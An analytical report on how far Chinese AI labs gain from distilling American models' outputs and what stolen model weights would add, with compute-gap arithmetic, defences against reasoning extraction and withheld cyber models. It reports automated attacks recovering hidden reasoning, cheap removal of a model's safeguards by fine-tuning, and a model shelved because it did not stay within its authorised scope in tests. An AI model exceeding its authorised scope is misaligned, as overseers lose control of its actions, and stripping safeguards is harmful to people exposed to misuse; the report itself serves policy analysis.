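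In September, Anthropic reported far larger numbers than in February. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million in three months, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes, and had concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. The increase may partly reflect better detection.

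OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in July, and linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort. Not all of the requests succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. The American agencies nonetheless wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

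Message counts are hard to convert into amounts of training data. Ho estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they would contain over a trillion tokens. That would be an enormous fine-tuning dataset, but only a few percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.

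In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explains that developers often use a strong model to clean and refine existing data, so many tokens of output may yield only a few good training tokens. He judged the effect of the campaigns described in Anthropic's February report to be very mixed, although he thought copying in a well-chosen area could bring large gains. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the result also depends on how much compute the follower has for training on the outputs it collects.

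Resemblance between models is weaker evidence of deliberate copying. Some Chinese models give answers measurably similar to those of American models and occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could pick up both traits from AI-written web pages.

ByteDance offers rare evidence of what happens when a company stops distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop in July 2026. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that one report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while a Chinese outlet reported Zhang's view that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap. Zhang also acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. He gave no figure, but he had little reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision.

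### From a compute gap to a number of months

The Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, has put a number on what distillation is worth. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours give its main results:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. An advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
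3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The step from compute to months relies on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use them. If the leader's effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, a follower with a fixed fraction of it is where the leader was some time ago:

months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

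A 16-fold disadvantage in compute equals a 13-month lag only if growth is about 13-fold a year (ln 16 / ln 13 ≈ 1.08 years). At that rate, 6.5 months, half as long, corresponds to the square root of 16, or fourfold. Distillation would thus be worth a fourfold increase in compute, reducing a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one.

A fourfold saving fits Ho's guess of several-fold but less than tenfold, and both estimates draw on the R1 experiment. At the same growth rate, a threefold saving would equal about five months and an eightfold saving nearly ten.

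The growth rate is the least certain input. If better methods contribute a factor of three a year, 13-fold growth a year requires the leaders' physical compute to grow about 4.3-fold a year. The public record supports very different rates. Grok 3, released 23 months after GPT-4, used 22 times as much training compute, which is fivefold growth a year. GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok 3, used only about three times as much as GPT-4, or 1.8-fold growth a year.

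The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that methods improve much faster than threefold a year. It compares models' training compute with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another.

| Assumption about growth | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold gap | Value of a fourfold saving |
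|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, methods improving threefold | 5.4-fold | 19.7 months | 9.9 months |
| Implied by the Institute for Progress | 13-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to Grok 3, methods improving threefold | 15-fold | 12.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Physical compute growing 4.3-fold, methods improving 16-fold | 69-fold | 7.9 months | 3.9 months |

In the last row, Chinese developers would be only about eight months behind without copying anything. That is close to the lag CAISI observed, so distillation would explain little of how closely they follow. But MIRI's rate may already include part of distillation's effect, because some of the models that reached old scores with less compute may have trained on stronger models' answers. Such answers are one source of better data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that better data may account for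 most of what researchers have credited to better algorithms. It also warns that changing the assumptions can move some estimates of progress by close to a factor of ten.

The 16-fold gap is also uncertain, because it covers all the laboratories' compute, much of which serves customers. If the gap in compute for research and training is tenfold, the formula gives a lead of 10.8 months, and subtracting 6.5 months leaves 4.3. A 16-fold gap leaves 6.5 months. Both results fall within the range of observed lags, so the observations can't show which starting figure is right.

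The estimate may also count gains from other sources as gains from distillation. Followers buy environments more cheaply after a delay, read papers and hear about promising methods. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to save effort, and estimates that it is worth more than 6.5 months in total. Chinese laboratories may also make up for part of their shortage through skill, in which case copying would explain less of their progress.

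In a second estimate, Saif Khan told The Economist that the gap could almost double without distillation. This offers less confirmation than it seems to, because Khan also co-wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an Institute for Progress report that recommends the government help companies counter distillation. Anthropic goes further, arguing that America could build a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed off distillation and the gaps in its chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells the models that followers copy.

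A reasonable central guess is that Chinese developers would be about a year behind without copied outputs, measured by public releases, but the evidence is also compatible with eight months or 20 months.

### What the new defences leave visible

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder. They hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic classifiers to spot attempts to extract it, and have closed a flaw that exposed it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The Economist reports that this might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

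Even a 99% cut in messages might leave enough to be useful. Applied evenly to the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report, it would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The comparison favours the distillers, because DeepSeek's examples were complete and carefully selected, while many of the remaining messages might be worthless.

OpenAI tested a narrower defence. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they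 measure how well it protects the reasoning, not the answers that every customer receives.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't change the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that broader policies might be needed.

Agents are especially difficult to protect from copying. When a customer uses Claude to write software through Anthropic's service, the model sends a request for each action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running a test, and most of these actions happen on the customer's own machine. The customer therefore sees what the model examined and in what order, what it changed and whether the result worked, even if the reasoning between the steps stays hidden. A rival can keep the sessions whose code passes its tests, fine-tune a model on them and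 continue with its own reinforcement learning.

A follower may also be able to reconstruct some of the missing reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to write a plausible chain of thought from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

To test how much the hidden reasoning adds, OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of one pretrained student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from what an ordinary user sees: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the agent's actions. After fine-tuning, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, however, OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*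 (2026) reports that it led only when both versions could use the largest amount of compute tested, while the version trained on visible material did better with less compute.

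## What stolen weights would give that rebuilding would not

A rival can learn much from a leader's visible answers, and OpenAI's test suggests that the hidden reasoning behind them adds less than you might expect. The table sorts the parts of a frontier model by how a rival could get them without theft. "Buy" includes free downloads.

| Component | Can a rival rebuild it? | Borrow it from outputs? | Buy it? | What only theft provides | Strength of the evidence |
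|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, within months so far | Only the visible outline | By hiring staff | Unpublished details | Strong for o1, thin for current methods |
| Base-model weights | Yes, in seven months to two years | Very little | Only published models | The leader's own base model | Strong |
| Weights after large-scale reinforcement learning | Yes, at a rising cost | Partly | Only published models | The finished model, to run and retrain freely | Moderate |
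| Data and RL environments | Partly | Partly | Often, after a delay | In-house material and users' conversations | Moderate |
| Hidden chains of thought | Similar ones, through its own training | In fragments or reconstructions | No | The complete originals | Strong on access, mixed on their value |
| Serving software | Yes | No | Free programs exist | The leader's own tools | Weak, since companies publish little |
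| Unreleased models | Yes, with few clues | No | No | The model itself | Mixed |

The training method has been the easiest part for rivals to rebuild. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, and much smaller teams then reproduced parts of the method. Theft could still save rivals time on unpublished details, though Thiergart notes that some of these may be only a couple of lines of code. But outsiders can't tell how many of the leaders' current methods they have already rebuilt.

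Rebuilding a base model takes longer than rebuilding reasoning training. Copied outputs help little, because companies normally sell only the finished model, and even the largest known collection of answers would amount to a few percent of a pretraining dataset. A company can instead start from someone else's published model, as Cursor did when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This saves the pretraining run, but published models trail the best closed ones by months. The leading American laboratories keep their best base models private, so a rival that wants one has to steal it.

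Stealing the finished weights would give a rival the results of reinforcement learning as well as the base model. According to figures cited by RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. At that rate, a thief could have spent $78 million to generate more than 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Without the weights, a rival can train on the leader's answers and then run its own reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning has become expensive. It is uncertain how much of the benefit of the leader's reinforcement learning a rival can get from the answers, because the best-documented experiments used small student models.

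Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that some Chinese laboratories distil mainly because they lack data. They can also buy data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House's committee on China, found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Theft could add data that a leading developer made in-house or collected from its users. Such datasets are large. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data filled more than 10 terabytes. Thieves who took only the weights would not get the data, but they would get a model that had already learned from it.

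Stolen weights would also expose a model's hidden reasoning. The model writes its chain of thought as ordinary tokens, which the developer withholds from customers, but thieves running the model on their own machines could read them all. They could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the single token a customer receives. No classifier or account ban would interrupt them. However, CNAS (2026) notes that ordinary distillation has one advantage over theft, which is that the answers come from American data centres, so a Chinese developer can save its own scarce chips for other work.

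Serving software splits a model across many chips, handles many requests at once and connects the model to tools such as a code editor. Free programs such as vLLM do much of this for published models, and a competent team could probably adapt them to a stolen model. The leader's extra tools might be harder to replace. For example, thieves who took only o1's weights would have had to build a scoring function like the one OpenAI used to pick the best of 1,000 answers.

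A rival gets the least help from unreleased models. It can't query them or buy access, and it may not know what they can do. It can still match them on its own, as Zhipu AI apparently did in 2026 with one ability of a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

### How much a delay is worth

Suppose a leader finishes a model in month 0. A rival gains the same ability when it steals the weights or when it finishes an equal model of its own, whichever happens first. Delaying the theft therefore gains the leader:

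months gained = min(later theft date, rebuild date) − min(earlier theft date, rebuild date)

"Min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The table shows what happens if better security delays a theft from month 1 to month 6 or 12. The rebuild times are R1's four-month lag behind o1-preview, the seven-month average lag of Chinese models, and the 13-month lag that the Institute for Progress would expect without distillation.

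| Rebuild time | Gain from moving the theft from month 1 to month 6 | Gain from moving it from month 1 to month 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 − 1 = 3 months | 4 − 1 = 3 months | 0 |
| 7 months | 6 − 1 = 5 months | 7 − 1 = 6 months | 1 month |
| 13 months | 6 − 1 = 5 months | 12 − 1 = 11 months | 6 months |

Delaying a theft extends the leader's lead only until the rival would have rebuilt the model anyway. If rebuilding takes four months, delaying a theft from month 6 to month 12 gains nothing, but delaying it from month 1 to month 4 gives the leader a lead of four months instead of one. If rebuilding takes 13 months, every month of delay in the table adds a month to the lead.

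A defender doesn't know in advance how long a rival will take to rebuild. If 4, 7 and 13 months are equally likely, postponing a theft from month 1 to month 6 delays the rival by 4.3 months on average. Postponing it another six months, to month 12, adds only 2.3 months. Each further month is worth less because the rival is more likely to have caught up already.

These rebuild times come from public release dates, but thieves can take weights as soon as they exist. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Adding two months to each rebuild time gives 6, 9 and 15 months. Delaying a theft from month 1 to month 12 would then set rivals back 5, 8 or 11 months.

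The gain can also recur, because leaders keep making new models. A rival that needs seven months to rebuild each model but steals every one after a month will stay a month behind. If security prevents each theft for six months, the rival will stay six months behind.

### Why early checkpoints are worth guarding

A rival could steal the base model and rebuild only the post-training, which followers have repeated quickly. It would then skip pretraining, the stage that has taken them longest.

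In an invented example, a leader finishes pretraining three months before month 0 and spends those three months on post-training. A rival steals the base model on the day pretraining ends and needs four months for its own post-training, so it has a comparable model in month 1. Without the theft, it would have needed until month 13. The leader then keeps the finished weights safe until month 12 when they might have been stolen in month 1. With a rebuild date of month 13, this would have gained 11 months. With a rebuild date of month 1, it gains nothing:

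min(12, 1) − min(1, 1) = 0

The result depends on how long post-training takes. If large-scale reinforcement learning takes the rival ten months, the rival finishes in month 7, and guarding the finished weights gains six months. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a stolen base model saves a smaller share of the work. Developers also save copies, called checkpoints, during training so they can restart after a failure. A rival that steals a later checkpoint has less work left to do.

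A stolen base model can also become more useful with time. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a forum post written after o1's announcement, makes this argument about published weights. It predicts that a larger base model might look harmless on release, when testers have not applied reasoning training, then become much more capable once outsiders learn to add that training cheaply. The same applies to stolen weights. The effect can be large, as when R1-Zero's training raised V3-Base's AIME score about fivefold.

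Recipes don't work equally well on every base model, so the rival might still need time to adapt one to the stolen model. But it would start with a base model that the leader had chosen for this kind of training. A laboratory that tightens security only shortly before release therefore leaves a valuable model exposed for months.

### Models that outsiders could not question

In 2026 American laboratories began to withhold models, or some of their abilities, because of what the models could do. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations after finding that it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI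 chose tiered access for GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Governments can also restrict access. In a letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) criticised the Commerce Department's handling of access to advanced models, including an order it gave Anthropic on 12 June.

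ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back every model for six more months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new models whose answers they could train on, so the real gap might hardly change.

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 is the main evidence against relying on this. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other leading Chinese models never succeeded.

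Anthropic has an interest in warning about a competitor's open model, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Zhipu AI's own figures show a larger gap with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified those results.

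GLM-5.3 does not show how quickly a rival could match a model that no outsider could learn from. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary customers could use a close relative of the restricted model. ChinaTalk also observes that building exploits is a form of programming, the area where Chinese laboratories seem to have learned most from American models. A developer might therefore copy general programming skill from models on sale and then train its own model on cyber tasks. It is uncertain how much Zhipu AI did this. If OpenAI kept a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra entirely in-house, rivals would have even less to learn from.

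If thieves had stolen Mythos Preview one month after its announcement, defenders' head start over them would have shrunk from five months to one. The true head start was somewhat longer, because Anthropic's employees had a version of the model six weeks before the announcement.

Withholding a model can also make its weights more valuable to a thief. Suppose a rival needs seven months to match a model on sale but 13 to match one it can't query. Delaying a theft from month 6 to month 12 would then set the rival back one month in the first case and six in the second. A laboratory that withholds a model but protects it no better than its others may give spies a stronger reason to steal it.

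### Why an attacker might want the weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers unreleased models the most attractive target if they speed up AI research. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast, and a country that steals the model gets the same speedup. Six months with the model would be worth 30 months of research at the old speed, unless a shortage of chips slowed the work. A month with this model could matter far more than a month with a chatbot, but the formula counts every month equally.

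An attacker might also want a model without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that behaviour away. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards and cut its refusal rate to 6%. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

Banerjee is less convinced that anyone would steal weights for money. A state such as Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI's prices, and selling access could expose the theft. The original developer could train the model to respond to a secret phrase, then try that phrase on the suspect service. A thief could instead sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but the price would be lower if published models were only a couple of months behind. Banerjee's post, which he calls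 hastily written, lists motives but gives no evidence about what any government has planned.

### Known leaks and thefts

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. RAND mentions two leaks, one of them arguable. They involved a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. American officials' accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 mostly concern copied outputs. In a letter that April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint, but described such theft as something that might happen.

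The best-documented theft in this field involved secrets. Thiergart recalls that an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A state that stole them would have good reasons to keep quiet, and *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* notes that the public might never learn of a successful attack. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels. The third is meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders, and only the fifth is meant to stop a state that has made the laboratory a top priority. Her estimate was informal, and the laboratories may have improved their security since.

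### What a thief would still lack

Weights don't contain a readable account of how the developer produced them. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the model's architecture and not much else. The thief would not find out how the developer filtered its text, which experiments failed or how it kept a large training run stable. A rival could keep training the stolen model, but it would need this knowledge to pretrain a better one from scratch. Banerjee notes that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might be an exception, since it might reveal some of the secrets when asked. He also thinks attackers capable of stealing weights would probably have taken many of the secrets too.

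A stolen model could still help a follower build its next model by writing training data, grading another model's attempts and doing some of the research. This would help the follower catch up, but the follower couldn't learn how to move ahead from a copy of the leader's model alone.

The thief also has to supply the chips, and how many depends on the purpose. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. One copy would require somewhat more, because running the model also takes working memory. Tom's Hardware describes the computing power needed to run GLM-5.3 at a workable speed as enormous. That may be true for a private person but not for a government. An intelligence agency that wanted a model to search for software flaws could probably find enough chips.

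Putting a stolen model to work across an economy, or using thousands of copies for AI research, would be much harder. The United States had about five times as much high-end AI computing capacity as China in October 2025, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without American sanctions. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. A Chinese laboratory that stole a leading model would still have to divide its chips between running it, serving customers and training a successor.
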